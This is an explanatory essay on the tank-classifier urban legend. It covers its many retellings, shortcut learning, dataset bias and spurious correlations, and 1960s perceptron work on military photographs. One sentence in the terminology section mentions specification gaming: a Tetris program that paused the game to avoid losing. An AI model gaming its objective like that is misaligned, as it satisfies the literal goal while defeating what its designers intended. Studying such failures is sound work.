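# The artillery and tank classifier story, and other cases of neural networks that learned the wrong cue

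## The story and the terms needed to judge it

The tank classifier story is a cautionary tale in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. In the story, the United States military trained an early neural network to find tanks in photographs, but the network learned to detect the weather or the time of day. Textbooks and lectures have repeated the story since at least the 1990s, though nobody has found an original source for it. Defense One's *Neural nets find niche* (2008) reported that almost everyone who worked on neural networks had heard a version.

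Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* gives the most common version of the story in full. The US Army wants a machine that detects camouflaged tanks. Researchers take 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a network on half of each kind and keep the rest for testing. The network learns to classify all 100 training photographs correctly, and then, without further training, correctly classifies the 100 it has never seen. The researchers hand it to the Pentagon, which soon returns it because it does no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers' tank photographs turn out to have all been taken on cloudy days and the ones without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones instead of detecting tanks.

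Fraser (1998) had told nearly the same story ten years earlier, with the same 200 photographs, and had added that it might be apocryphal. Yudkowsky also writes that he had met several versions and never traced their origin. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* (2015) describes a search that found older tellings but no confirmed event, and its author thought it likely that someone had made the story up to illustrate a point. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports a much longer investigation, in which its author and several others searched for more than half a decade and found only secondary sources citing one another. It concludes that the event did not happen as usually told. A failed search can't prove that no such project ever existed, but without a confirmed source, the story's figures, including the 200 photographs, can't be used as data.

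### How a classifier is trained and tested

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. The one in the story sorts photographs into two categories, tank and no tank. A computer represents each photograph as a grid of numbers, with one or more for each pixel. A neural network classifies the grid using simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. In some versions of the story, the network is a perceptron, the trainable pattern classifier that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s.

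Training needs labelled examples, which here are photographs with the right answer already recorded by a person. The weights typically start out random. The program produces an answer for each photograph, and if the answer disagrees with the label, the training procedure shifts the weights a little towards values that would have given the right one. After enough rounds, the answers match the labels. Nobody gives the network a definition of a tank, so it can come to rely on any property of the picture that helps it match the labels, such as a gun barrel, a shadow or the overall brightness. Such a property is a *cue*, and the cue that the makers wanted the classifier to use is the *intended feature*.

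The labels alone don't determine which rule a network learns. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. Yudkowsky gives the example of black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side. Each has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ possible ways of sorting them into yes and no. Each labelled image rules out half of the remaining ways, so a hundred labels subtract only 100 from the exponent $2^{65{,}536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. The design of the network and of its training, which researchers call its inductive bias, determines which rule it learns, and nothing guarantees that this is the rule its makers intended.

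A network might simply memorize the label of each training photograph and fail on new ones. Researchers can easily catch this with a *held-out test*, for which they split the available data at random before training and set one part aside. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls this an i.i.d. test (for "independent and identically distributed") because the same process produced both parts. But anything the photographer did throughout the collection also affects the held-out pictures, so the test can miss a network that relies on it.

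An *external test* uses examples collected separately, at another place or time or by other people. Accidental patterns in the first collection may be absent from the new examples, but they can also recur. If the Pentagon's photographer had also waited for clouds before photographing the tanks, the network would have passed again. Geirhos and colleagues ask for o.o.d. ("out-of-distribution") tests, which use new data that also differ from the training data in some systematic way. A good o.o.d. test also has a known right answer.

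They also built a small case to show the gap between the two kinds of test. They trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing on pictures with a different arrangement, because it had learned position. At least three rules would have passed the held-out test: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. They stress that no amount of testing on similar data could show which rule the network had learned. Unlike the tank story, this result can be checked, because they published their code.

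### The story in numbers

Suppose that every photograph has a mean brightness on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. This brightness averages 90 on cloudy days and 150 on sunny days, and on both it follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 10. As in the story, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days. A simple rule would label a photograph "tank" if its mean brightness is below 120 and "no tank" otherwise. Even a single perceptron unit could implement this rule, because an average is a weighted sum with equal weights.

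The threshold is three standard deviations from each mean. A normal variable falls at least that far from its mean in a given direction with probability $1-\Phi(3) \approx 0.00135$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the rule misclassifies about 0.13% of photographs. On 100 held-out photographs, it makes about 0.1 errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is $0.99865^{100}$, or about 87%. A rule that contains no information about tanks will therefore most likely get a perfect held-out score.

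Next, let someone take new photographs, half of them with tanks, on days that have no connection with where the tanks are. Write $c$ for the share of these photographs that fall below the threshold. The rule is right on the tank photographs that happen to be dark, a share $c$, and on the empty ones that happen to be bright, a share $1-c$. Its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}c + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-c) = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

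which is chance, whatever the weather was like. (If the army had switched to taking its tanks out only in sunshine, the rule would be wrong on more than 99% of photographs, far worse than a coin.)

The held-out test showed that the network had certainly learned something in the pictures that went with the labels, and that carried over from the training photographs to the rest of the batch. Luck can be ruled out, because somebody guessing 100 labels by coin flips would get them all right with probability $2^{-100}$, about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. But a perfect score has a probability of about 0.87 under the brightness rule and 1 under a flawless tank detector, so the result favours the tank detector by only 1.15 to 1. A bigger held-out test would hardly have helped the researchers in practice, because with 10,000 photographs from the same batch, the brightness rule would make about 13 mistakes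 and still look superb.

Ten photographs in which tanks and weather varied independently would have been a far better test. If, for each photograph, one coin flip decides whether it shows a tank and another decides whether the day is cloudy, the brightness rule gets all ten right about once in 1,024 tries.

| What the classifier goes by | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | New photographs, weather unrelated to tanks |
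|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of each training photograph, otherwise a guess | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Brightness below 120 | 99.87% | 99.87% | 50% |
| The tank itself (idealised) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The example is deliberately crude. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* notes that people who train image classifiers today commonly rescale the pixels, which tends to remove overall brightness as a cue. Shadows or the texture of the sky could still serve as cues after rescaling, and the arithmetic for them would be the same.

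### Names for what went wrong

The top row of the table is *overfitting*, in which a network fits accidents of the training examples and so does badly even on a held-out test. In the standard story, the network passes the held-out test, and its fault is *dataset bias*, a systematic difference between the collected data and the situations they should represent. More photographs from the same two days would fix a network that had memorised its examples, but would not help one that had learned the clouds. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* observes that people who retell the story often miss this distinction. In some versions, the network already fails on pictures held back from the original batch.

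Dataset bias in real collections tends to be less dramatic. The same essay cites a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, who tested classifiers trained on one well-known image collection on images from another. A car classifier dropped from 57% to 36%, which is a serious loss, but none of the pairings they tried fell to near zero.

The biased data contains a *spurious correlation*, here the link between darkness and tanks. In statistics, the phrase means a correlation that does not come from one thing causing the other. Bell and Wang surveyed the machine learning literature, beginning with 65 papers, and found very few that used a causal definition. Researchers instead judged a correlation by whether it was relevant to the task, whether it held up on unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether using it did harm. A correlation can be spurious by one of these definitions and not by another.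 The range of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious to a statistician, but Bell and Wang note that someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring the light.

For the tank story, the most useful definition of a spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label that holds in the collected data but not where the system will be used. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) instead defines the term by relevance to the task. It counts a correlation between the label and an input feature as spurious if the feature is irrelevant to the task as its makers intend it, however reliably the correlation holds. The two definitions would give different answers if an army moved its tanks only under cloud. Brightness would then be a reliable cue for that army's tanks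 even though it is irrelevant to what a tank is, so the correlation would be spurious only under the survey's definition.

That survey also separates correlations by where they arise. Some exist in the world, such as water birds appearing mostly near water, while others come from how the data were sampled, such as a photographer's signature appearing only on the pictures of water birds. The correlation in the standard tank story comes from sampling, because tanks and clouds were linked only by the days on which the photographs were taken.

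A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a classifier may or may not use it. A decision rule that does use it is a *shortcut*, which scores well until the correlation breaks. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) expresses this formally. A shortcut solution $\theta_s$ performs well under the training distribution, but under a different distribution $\mathcal{P}_{out}$ its loss (a measure of error) satisfies $L_{\mathcal{P}_{out}}(\theta_s) \gg L_{\mathcal{P}_{out}}(\theta^*)$, where $\theta^*$ can stand for the intended solution. With error rate as the loss, the brightness rule goes from 0.13% to 50%, while an ideal tank detector stays at zero.

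A *proxy* is a cue that stands in for another property. In the story, brightness stood in for weather, and weather stood in for tanks in that one collection. Henderson and Rothe (2017) use the word this way in *Picasso*, where they retell the story, also as possibly apocryphal, and describe the fault as training on a proxy feature instead of the intended one. Their software draws *heatmaps*, pictures that show which parts of an input most influenced a classifier's decision. They tried it on a photograph of a tank with VGG16, a widely used image network. Covering parts of the sky left the answer unchanged, while covering parts of the treads greatly reduced the network's confidence. This is reassuring, but it covers only one network and one photograph. Proxies can also be informative. A hospital's label on an X-ray, for example, can indicate how ill its patients tend to be, but relying on it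 becomes a problem when the X-rays come from somewhere else.

*Distribution shift* is a change in the make-up of the inputs between training and use. Dataset bias usually causes one, because the system receives inputs in use that the collection left out, but a shift can also occur when the original data were fair. Suppose the army buys a new camera that darkens every picture by 40 points. Sunny photographs now average 110, about 84% of them fall below the threshold, and the brightness rule reports tanks in empty woods. This would happen even if every picture with a tank were still cloudy and every picture without one still sunny.

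The last term, *specification gaming*, means satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designers intended. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to play Tetris and learned to pause the game to avoid losing. They treat such cases as related to shortcuts, whereas *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues for separating the two because better data can fix a biased dataset but not a wrong objective. Photographs of tanks in all weathers would very likely have fixed the army's classifier, but more Tetris would not have stopped the program from pausing as long as its only objective was not to lose.

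## The retellings: what the versions say and where they disagree

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and critic of artificial intelligence, seems to have given the tank story its first wide audience. A version close to his appears in an episode of *The Machine That Changed the World*, a documentary series that the BBC broadcast in November 1991. The following year he and his brother Stuart published the story in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992), which sets it in the early days of the perceptron. The army photographs a wood without tanks, then the same wood with tanks clearly sticking out from behind the trees. The network learns to separate the two sets and also correctly sorts pictures that the researchers held back. To make sure, they take more pictures in the same wood, and the network fails completely on them. Someone eventually notices that the original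 tank pictures were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell a wood with shadows from a wood without them.

The brothers call this "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications" (connectionism is the attempt to model the mind with neural networks) and cite no source. Hubert Dreyfus's book *What Computers Still Can't Do*, also from 1992, contains nearly the same passage. *Detecting Tanks*, by Jeff Kaufman, points out that this version omits the words "the legend of", so readers of the book met the story as plain history. The book is a revision of one from 1972 that doesn't include the story. Dreyfus had spent those twenty years collecting arguments against artificial intelligence, so he probably came across this one during that time.

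Two more versions date from 1994. Fernando Pereira, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, told the story in RISKS Digest, a moderated mailing list about the dangers of computers. In his version, a US defence contractor trains the network, it fails on pictures the client supplies, and the cue is average brightness. He called the story possibly apocryphal and asked whether it had happened or was just "urban folklore". Royston Goodacre, Mark Neal and Douglas Kell used the story in a tutorial on analysing chemical data and credited the BBC science programme *Horizon*. They may have been thinking of the 1991 series, or there may have been a second broadcast.

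Some people remember hearing it earlier. Chris Brew wrote in 2017 that he had heard it in 1984, with pigeons in place of the neural network. An anonymous reader remembers a lecturer telling it on a master's course in 1990, and the computer scientist Edward Fredkin traced it to a remark of his own at a meeting in the 1960s. All three were looking back over decades and may have the dates wrong. If Brew remembers correctly, though, even the neural network varies between versions.

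### Twelve versions

Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects more than twenty tellings. They include a computer science lecture at Rice University (2002), an essay by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles (2006), a statistics textbook by Gordon Rugg (2007), a beginner's guide to artificial intelligence by Blay Whitby (2012) and a comment by the Reddit user mantrap2 (2015). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told his version in the Web of Stories video *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, recorded in January 2011. Another version appears in *Stardate 20011113.1448* (2001), a post on the blog USS Clueless.

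| Year and teller | Supposed time and place | What the network had to find | What it learned instead | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (similar story on the BBC, 1991) | Early days of the perceptron; the army | Tanks partly hidden in a wood | Shadows: tanks on a sunny day | New pictures from the same wood |
| 1994, Pereira in RISKS Digest | No date; a US defence contractor | Tanks, some camouflaged | Average brightness, direction not given | New pictures from the client |
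| 1994, Goodacre and colleagues | No date or place | Tanks in forest scenes | Weather: tanks on a sunny day | A new set of pictures |
| 1998, Fraser | 1980s; the Pentagon | Tanks behind trees | Colour of the sky: tanks on a cloudy day | New pictures that the Pentagon commissioned |
| 2001, USS Clueless | No date; aerial reconnaissance | Warsaw Pact tanks as against NATO tanks | Shadows: NATO tanks in sunlight | Too many wrong answers, then an analysis of the network |
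| 2002, Rice lecture | Operation Desert Storm (1991) | Enemy tanks as against friendly ones | Clear pictures with blue sky as against fuzzy spy photographs | In a field test, unmanned tanks shot at nothing or at everything |
| 2006, Hayles | No date; the army | Real tanks as against plywood cutouts | Clouds, direction not given | New pictures with both kinds in one landscape |
| 2007, Rugg | No date; NATO researchers | NATO tanks as against Warsaw Pact tanks | Weather: NATO tanks in sunny Arizona, the others on grey winter steppe | A failed demonstration for the military |
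| 2008, Yudkowsky | No date; the US Army | Camouflaged tanks among trees | Weather: tanks on cloudy days | The Pentagon's own tests |
| 2011, Minsky for Web of Stories | No date; a US research institution | Camouflaged tanks in a forest | Total light, because of a difference in developing the film | Someone found out a few hours later |
| 2012, Whitby | No date; an army range with sand dunes | Tanks | Angle of the shadows: tanks in the morning | It answered "tank" when a dune hid the whole tank |
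| 2015, mantrap2 | 1980s; US Army tests in northern Germany | Tanks, for a missile's guidance system | Trees | Tests in other surroundings |

### Sunny tanks and cloudy tanks

Most of these tellers agree that the network relied on the light, but they disagree about which pictures were bright. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Goodacre and colleagues, and a 1997 book on decision support by Vasant Dhar and Roger Stein all put the tanks in sunshine. Fraser put them under cloud in 1998, as did most later tellers whose network has to find tanks in a landscape, including David Gerhard in 2003, Yudkowsky in 2008 and Dennis Polis in 2012. But in James Bridle's book *New Dark Age* (2018), the tanks were photographed on a clear morning and the empty forest on a cloudy afternoon.

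Both versions can't be true of the same photographs. Few people noticed the switch, probably because the punchline only needs a contrast between two days and works equally well either way round. People retelling the story can get other details wrong without spoiling it.

The versions with two armies also disagree about which side's tanks are in the sun. The American or NATO tanks are in the sun in Rugg's book, in USS Clueless and in the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio's version, which the *New York Times* printed in 2017. The Soviet tanks are in the sun in a software tutorial from 2000 by Daniel Franklin and Philippe Crochat, and in the documentation of SANN, a neural network program. The SANN version adds a test on a simulated battlefield, where the network mistakes trees and the local wildlife for enemies.

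Other versions don't involve the weather. In Minsky's version, the researchers had two rolls of film that had been developed differently, so one set of pictures was slightly darker than the other. In Whitby's, the photographer took pictures of the range in the morning, while the army was driving its tanks there, and returned after lunch to photograph the empty range from the same angles. By then the shadows had moved. Shadows would have been harder for a network to detect than a difference in total brightness, because it would have had to register where in the picture the dark patches fell.

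The versions differ even more on how the problem was discovered. In Rugg's, the researchers embarrass themselves in front of officers they want funding from. In the Rice lecture, the unmanned tanks do nothing on bright days and fire wildly on hazy ones. In Whitby's, the team becomes suspicious when the network correctly reports a tank that is completely hidden behind a dune. A former Cornell student, writing in a 2017 online discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, remembered a lecture in which the network never fails. In that version, people began to wonder how a single-layer perceptron could be finding tanks after theorists proved that it can only separate categories that a weighted sum can tell apart. The student suspected that the lecturer had it wrong.

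People retelling the story also move it closer to their own time. Dreyfus and Dreyfus place it around 1960, Fraser places it in the 1980s, and Andrew Ilachinski, in a 2001 book on cellular automata, says the army did it "recently". The Desert Storm version is the easiest to reject. The operation ended in February 1991, and the BBC broadcast a similar story that November, so a new failure would have had to become a legend about the earliest perceptrons within nine months.

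At least one version is internally inconsistent. Alexander Harrowell, writing in 2017, describes a 1980s network that searched reconnaissance photographs for Soviet tanks. In his account, it succeeded because the Red Army usually trained in good weather and because a satellite could see the tanks only under a clear sky. But a satellite also needs a clear sky to photograph an empty field. Clear weather could not have separated the two sets of photographs unless the researchers had filled the "no tank" set with pictures of clouds.

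### Copies and blends

Many of the twenty tellings were plainly based on somebody else's text, so they are much weaker evidence than twenty independent accounts would be. Hugh Cartwright's chemistry book of 2000 repeats the passage by Goodacre and colleagues almost word for word. Linda Null and Julia Lobur's textbook on computer architecture (2003) closely follows Fraser. Their version and Fraser's both have 100 photographs of each kind with half locked away, a suspicious Pentagon, random results on the new pictures, and a closing joke that the authorities are now the "proud owner" of an expensive machine for recognising sunshine. But Null and Lobur leave out Fraser's doubts and write that the US military carried out a project exactly like the one described.

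A caveat can also be lost when a story is quoted. The forum post *Machine learning and unintended consequences* quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's paper on artificial intelligence and global risk. The quoted passage starts with the US Army wanting to detect camouflaged tanks, without the caveat in his blog version.

Branwen suggests that the Dreyfus text became the standard one, which careful writers return to. That explains some of the later versions, but the details of others suggest a second standard text. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, Pereira, and Goodacre and colleagues don't say how many photographs there were, while Fraser and Yudkowsky both have 200 photographs, the Pentagon, and tanks photographed on cloudy days. *New Dark Age* seems to combine the two versions, because it has Fraser's hundred photographs of each kind, with fifty held back, and the sunshine of the Dreyfus version.

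The numbers therefore reached print about six years after the story did. They may be older than that, since a detail can circulate by word of mouth long before anyone writes it down, and Branwen notes that the image counts in a 1964 paper on recognising tanks match the ones in the story. The delay is still a reason to suspect that someone added them later, because witnesses usually get vaguer with time.

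### Trees, artillery and the 1970s

In mantrap2's version, the US Army is testing image recognition for missiles and gets excellent results with NATO tanks in northern Germany. The same systems do shockingly badly elsewhere because they had been responding to trees with small tank-like features. Other vehicles in the same forests scored about as high as the tanks, while tanks alone on desert ranges didn't register. By changing the vehicle and the surroundings separately, these tests could show which of the two the systems were using. The comment begins "I remember this kind of thing", but its writer doesn't name a project or explain how they knew about it.

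The reader who took the master's course in 1990 recalls a similar case from an article or textbook of the time, but no longer knows which one. A project funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, was meant to tell Russian, European and American tanks apart. The system learned to detect trees instead, because the American tanks stood on open ground and the Russian ones in forests.

Branwen's collection includes networks that detect trees, but none that count them. None of the versions is about artillery or set in the 1970s, and web searches for such versions find nothing. The closest to artillery is Whitby's version, in which the tip of a tank's gun sticks out from behind a sand dune. The dates that tellers give skip from the early perceptrons to the 1980s. Because so much of the retelling is oral, someone may well have told an artillery version in a lecture in the 1970s, but there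 is no text to show it.

### The clock on the station wall

In December 2005 a member of an online robotics forum, who signed himself Steve, told a story similar to the tank story about a busy Japanese subway system. To prevent overcrowding, the operators trained a neural network on photographs of full and empty platforms, planning to have it control the turnstiles using a camera feed. It worked perfectly for many months, until on a public holiday it locked the turnstiles with hardly anyone inside. The network had learned to read the clock on the wall opposite the camera, and it shut the turnstiles at the same rush-hour times every day. Steve couldn't remember where he had heard the story and thought he probably had some details wrong.

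Miller (2005), in *Those Silly AI programs*, replied the next day with a tank story. In his version, the researchers photograph tanks in the morning and cars and other vehicles at the same spot in the afternoon, and the network tells the tanks from the other vehicles by the colour of the sky. So the two legends were circulating together, and reading one was enough to remind someone of the other.

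The clock is a more reliable cue than the clouds, because rush hour really does fill platforms, while the clouds were correlated with the tanks only because of when the pictures were taken. The network goes wrong only on days without a rush hour, such as public holidays. The story is harder to believe technically. A crowd changes much more of the picture than the hands of a clock do, so a network trained to separate full platforms from empty ones would more likely learn to detect the crowd first.

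The science fiction writer Peter Watts had already used the idea. Readers in the 2017 discussion of *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* remembered it from one of his Rifters novels, probably the first, *Starfish* (1999). One recalled that a neural network controls a station's ventilation using live video of the passengers. The network relies on an analogue clock visible to one of its cameras, because individual people move more or less at random but overall traffic is very regular. When the clock stops during a rush hour, people begin to suffocate.

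If that memory is accurate, the novel came out six years before Steve's message. Steve may have half-remembered Watts's scene and reduced the deaths to an inconvenience at the turnstiles, or Watts may have based the scene on a story that was already circulating. Steve doesn't name the station or the year.

### What the marks of a legend can show

Branwen compares the tank story with the usual features of urban legends and finds that it has nearly all of them. It is funny, it has a clear dramatic arc and a moral, and it plays on a distrust of neural networks that is as old as the networks. Its link to the US military, a respected institution, gives it authority. It spreads mostly by word of mouth. Thom Blake, who tried and failed to trace it in 2011, had heard it both in a computer ethics class and at academic conferences, and one participant in the 2017 discussion had believed it until that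 day because a professor who also believed it had taught it to him. The versions contradict one another but give oddly exact details. People who are sure that the story is false still tell it, and Defense One retold it after warning readers that it might be apocryphal.

Kaufman had come to a similar view in 2015 by looking for the source. A commenter on the forum LessWrong had suggested the report of an army data collection at Fort Carson, Colorado, in November 1993. Kaufman ruled it out because Dreyfus and Dreyfus were in print by 1992. In *Detecting Tanks* he gave three reasons for thinking that someone had made the story up:

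- Even the earliest tellers call it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although the event could have happened only five to ten years before the 1992 paper.
- The story lets its audience feel superior to the experts of the day, who were, after all, experts.
- Many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody has come forward to set the record straight.

In 2017 he withdrew part of this himself, after a reader pointed him to the 1964 paper on tank recognition. He added a note that researchers had been working on the problem much earlier than he had thought. That gave a real event thirty years instead of ten to turn into a legend, which is plenty of time. The appeal to vanity explains why people repeat the story, but people also enjoy repeating true stories about experts' embarrassing mistakes. The silence of the participants is the best of the three arguments, but it is weaker for a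 military project, whose staff may not have been free to talk, and weaker still if the project ended thirty years before the story became famous.

The contradictions between the versions show that the story was passed on unreliably, but they too are poor evidence of whether it is true. If an army contractor really did train a perceptron on photographs from a sunny day and a cloudy day in 1962, and lecturers then repeated the news for three decades, the tellers would disagree by the 1990s about the weather, the number of photographs and which army was involved, just as they do. They would disagree in the same way if somebody had invented the story.

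Branwen's firmer verdict draws on documents from the 1960s as well as on the retellings. A better argument from the retellings themselves is that their citations go back no further than Dreyfus, whereas even a badly distorted story can usually be traced to a real document. Branwen gives the example of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, a founding event of artificial intelligence, whose organisers supposedly claimed that one graduate student could solve computer vision in a summer. Their actual proposal said that ten researchers might make a significant advance on one or more problems in two months. Minsky does not identify a source for the tank story either. In the same interview he describes a friend's perceptron whose data he had inspected himself, but he places the tank project only at "one of our research institutions".

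A more recent retelling misrepresents a real experiment. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published an experiment with a classifier that told wolves from husky dogs by the snow in the background. They had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would spot the fault when given software-generated explanations of its decisions. About a year later, in June 2017, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was presenting it as a network that had learned the wrong thing by accident. Readers can correct this mistake only because they can check the original paper.

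## The archives: what neural networks did with military photographs in the 1960s

Researchers used neural networks to analyze military photographs in the 1960s, and at least two projects aimed to detect tanks. Some of the records survive in technical journals and in files the CIA has released. None of these records describes a network that learned to recognize the weather instead of tanks, but they include enough detail to judge whether one could have.

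### Silhouettes for the Mark I Perceptron

In March 1961 Albert Murray, an engineer at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, told a conference in Washington about tests with the Mark I Perceptron, the machine on which Rosenblatt tried out his theory. The Navy had paid for the tests to see whether such machines could help people who search aerial photographs. Murray's paper *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation* describes an artificial retina of 20 by 20 light sensors, each of which registered only black or white. An ordinary aerial photograph therefore came out as a jumble of black spots, so Murray's team traced objects from real photographs, filled in the outlines and copied the silhouettes on to slides. A second projector added a background of random lines or dots.

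The team began with letters of the alphabet, training the machine to respond to an X and ignore everything else. They then moved to ships and to aircraft parked in revetments, which are banked walls that protect them.

| What the machine had to detect | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The letter X, among nine other letters | 10 of 10 (100%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| A ship against a background of lines or dots | 20 of 24 (83%) | 3 of 24 (12%) |
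| An aircraft inside a revetment | 11 of 12 (92%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

In the tests with letters, the machine mistook E and O for an X every time, but K, which has diagonal strokes like an X, only once in ten tries. Murray doesn't explain why. The machine wasn't recognizing an X by the features a person would use. False alarms became rarer when the team also taught the machine which shapes to ignore and let it look at each picture in four positions. In tests with simple shapes, the two measures together reduced false alarms for an X from 27% to none, though in only 30 trials.

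The revetment test came closest to checking which cues the machine used. The team trained it to detect an aircraft inside a revetment, with a little training to ignore empty revetments, and then tested it on each part alone. It responded to the aircraft alone twice in twelve tries and never to the empty revetment, so neither part was usually enough to trigger a response. But an aircraft inside a revetment also covers more of the retina than either part does, and a machine that only added up the dark area could have produced similar results. Murray reports no test that would rule this out. The samples were also small, so a score of 11 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%.

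Weather could not have influenced any of these results, because the team showed the machine only silhouettes from a slide projector. The only tanks in the paper are storage tanks, not battle tanks, and the team represented them as a regular grid of dots. The machine recognised the full grid in all 20 tries on a plain background, but in only 20% of tries against a background of lines.

Murray wanted the next machine to have some grey scale so that it could take in real photographs. It could then have used brightness as a cue. Given real photographs, the Mark I could have done so too, even though it reduced pictures to black and white, because on a dull day more of its sensors would have fallen below the level that counted as white.

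### The CIA's photographic centre

The National Photographic Interpretation Center (NPIC), which the CIA ran, had more film than its staff could look at. In *Undercover Algorithm*, O'Connor (2023) uses declassified papers to trace the center's attempts to get help from machines. The center's director, Arthur Lundahl, later estimated that his staff had worked 200,000 hours of overtime in a single building. In October 1960, soon after the first successful spy satellite flight, he asked for equipment that could tell man-made features from natural ones. In March 1963 he sent a handwritten note to John Cain, his head of research, asking whether they wanted to support the perceptron.

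O'Connor writes that the Mark I's retina could detect different shades of grey. Murray says it could not, and his account is more reliable because he ran experiments on the machine.

The CIA's files also contain the staff's account of two briefings that month, *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963). One briefing covered the perceptron work, whose Navy funding was due to run out in June. By the time of the briefing, the perceptron's developers were using it only for the last step, recognising an object, and had turned to other methods for finding the object and separating it from its surroundings. The other briefing covered CONFLEX I, a "conditioned reflex computer" finished in November 1962, which learned to identify pictures of staff members during a demonstration. It appeared to NPIC's planners to be derived from the perceptron. They were impressed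 by both, but wanted to know more before setting up a full programme.

A technical paper attached to the memo explains how one research group meant to find objects in a photograph. A scanner sampled the picture at 50 points to the inch and recorded each point on a scale of sixteen intensity levels. A computer then drew an imaginary square frame around each point and calculated the mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the intensities along the frame. If $A$ is the intensity of the point in the middle, the point counted as part of an object when

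$$|A-m| \ge \max(1, K\sigma),$$

with $K$ set to 2. Frames 8 and 16 points wide missed a seaplane ramp in the test photograph, and one 32 points wide found it.

The researchers chose this rule because objects tend to differ from their immediate surroundings, but it also removes the effect of the overall light level. If a brighter day adds the same amount to every point, $A$ and $m$ rise together, $\sigma$ stays the same, and the computer marks the same points. So by 1963 at least one group was already using a method that would have protected it from the error in the simplest version of the tank story.

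In June 1963 Cain's staff proposed using machines for the first look through new film, most of which showed nothing of interest. They thought all the perceptron-like systems shared one weakness, which was that somebody had to standardise an object's size and orientation before the machine could recognise it. Engineers called this step prenormalization, and most of the work at the time was about it.

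O'Connor dates the end of NPIC's perceptron research to January 1966, when NPIC awarded a target-recognition contract that left out the perceptron. In this account, no embarrassing discovery about photographs ended the programme. The officials who justified the contract listed four rival systems, including an Army "Tactical Target Recognizer" and Stanford's Minos II, and considered all of them seriously deficient for practical use. The Mark I went to the Smithsonian Institution in 1967.

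### Tanks against background, 1966

A contractor, whose name the censors removed, tested a perceptron-like classifier on tanks, and its report of 29 April 1966 is among the released CIA papers. *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* describes a scanner whose output was supposed to stay the same regardless of an object's position or orientation in the picture. The contractor had planned to feed this output into CONFLEX I, but the machine's disc memory failed, so programmers simulated CONFLEX I on two ordinary computers.

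The scanner moved a narrow slit across the photograph and recorded the light that came through as a wave, then repeated this with slits at other angles. Moving the object changed when its part of the wave arrived but not the shape of that part, and turning the object changed the order in which the shapes arrived. Ten electronic filters compared the wave with ten fixed curves, and counters recorded how often each curve matched well enough. The counts did not depend on timing, so they stayed roughly the same when the object moved or turned.

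A computer turned each of the ten counts into 100 values of $+1$ or $-1$. It multiplied these 1,000 values by adjustable weights and added up the results, and the sign of the total was the answer. The program trained the weights much as a perceptron does, though on filter counts instead of pixels, until it made no mistakes on the training pictures.

In the main tank test, the contractor trained the system on tanks and on backgrounds of natural terrain and other man-made objects. On held-out examples, the system correctly classified 88.9% of the tanks and 61.4% of the backgrounds. The contractor reported a weighted overall score of 84.3%.

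The overall score is much less impressive than it sounds. If $w$ is the share of test pictures that showed tanks, then

$$88.9w + 61.4(1-w) = 84.3,$$

which gives $w \approx 0.83$. About five in every six test pictures must have shown a tank, so a machine that answered "tank" every time would have scored about 83%. The separate scores are more useful. If the test had contained equal numbers of each kind, the system would have got about 75% right, which is clearly better than guessing but includes a false alarm on nearly four backgrounds in ten.

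The same imbalance appears elsewhere in the report. In a test of runways against orchards, with an alternative set of filters, the system classified 96.7% of the orchards correctly but only 16.7% of the runways, so it was calling nearly everything an orchard. In the pooled results for targets against backgrounds, the system with those filters correctly classified 76.9% of 471 targets and 63.2% of 408 backgrounds. Many of these pictures were training pictures that the contractor had only moved or turned, so the pooled figures are not from a proper held-out test.

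The scanner did well at its main purpose. The contractor tested it on a new set of tank pictures turned to four different angles, and it recognised 43 to 45 of the 50 or 52 pictures at each angle. Overall it recognised 178 of 206, or 86%, and a standard statistical test showed no sign that the angle mattered.

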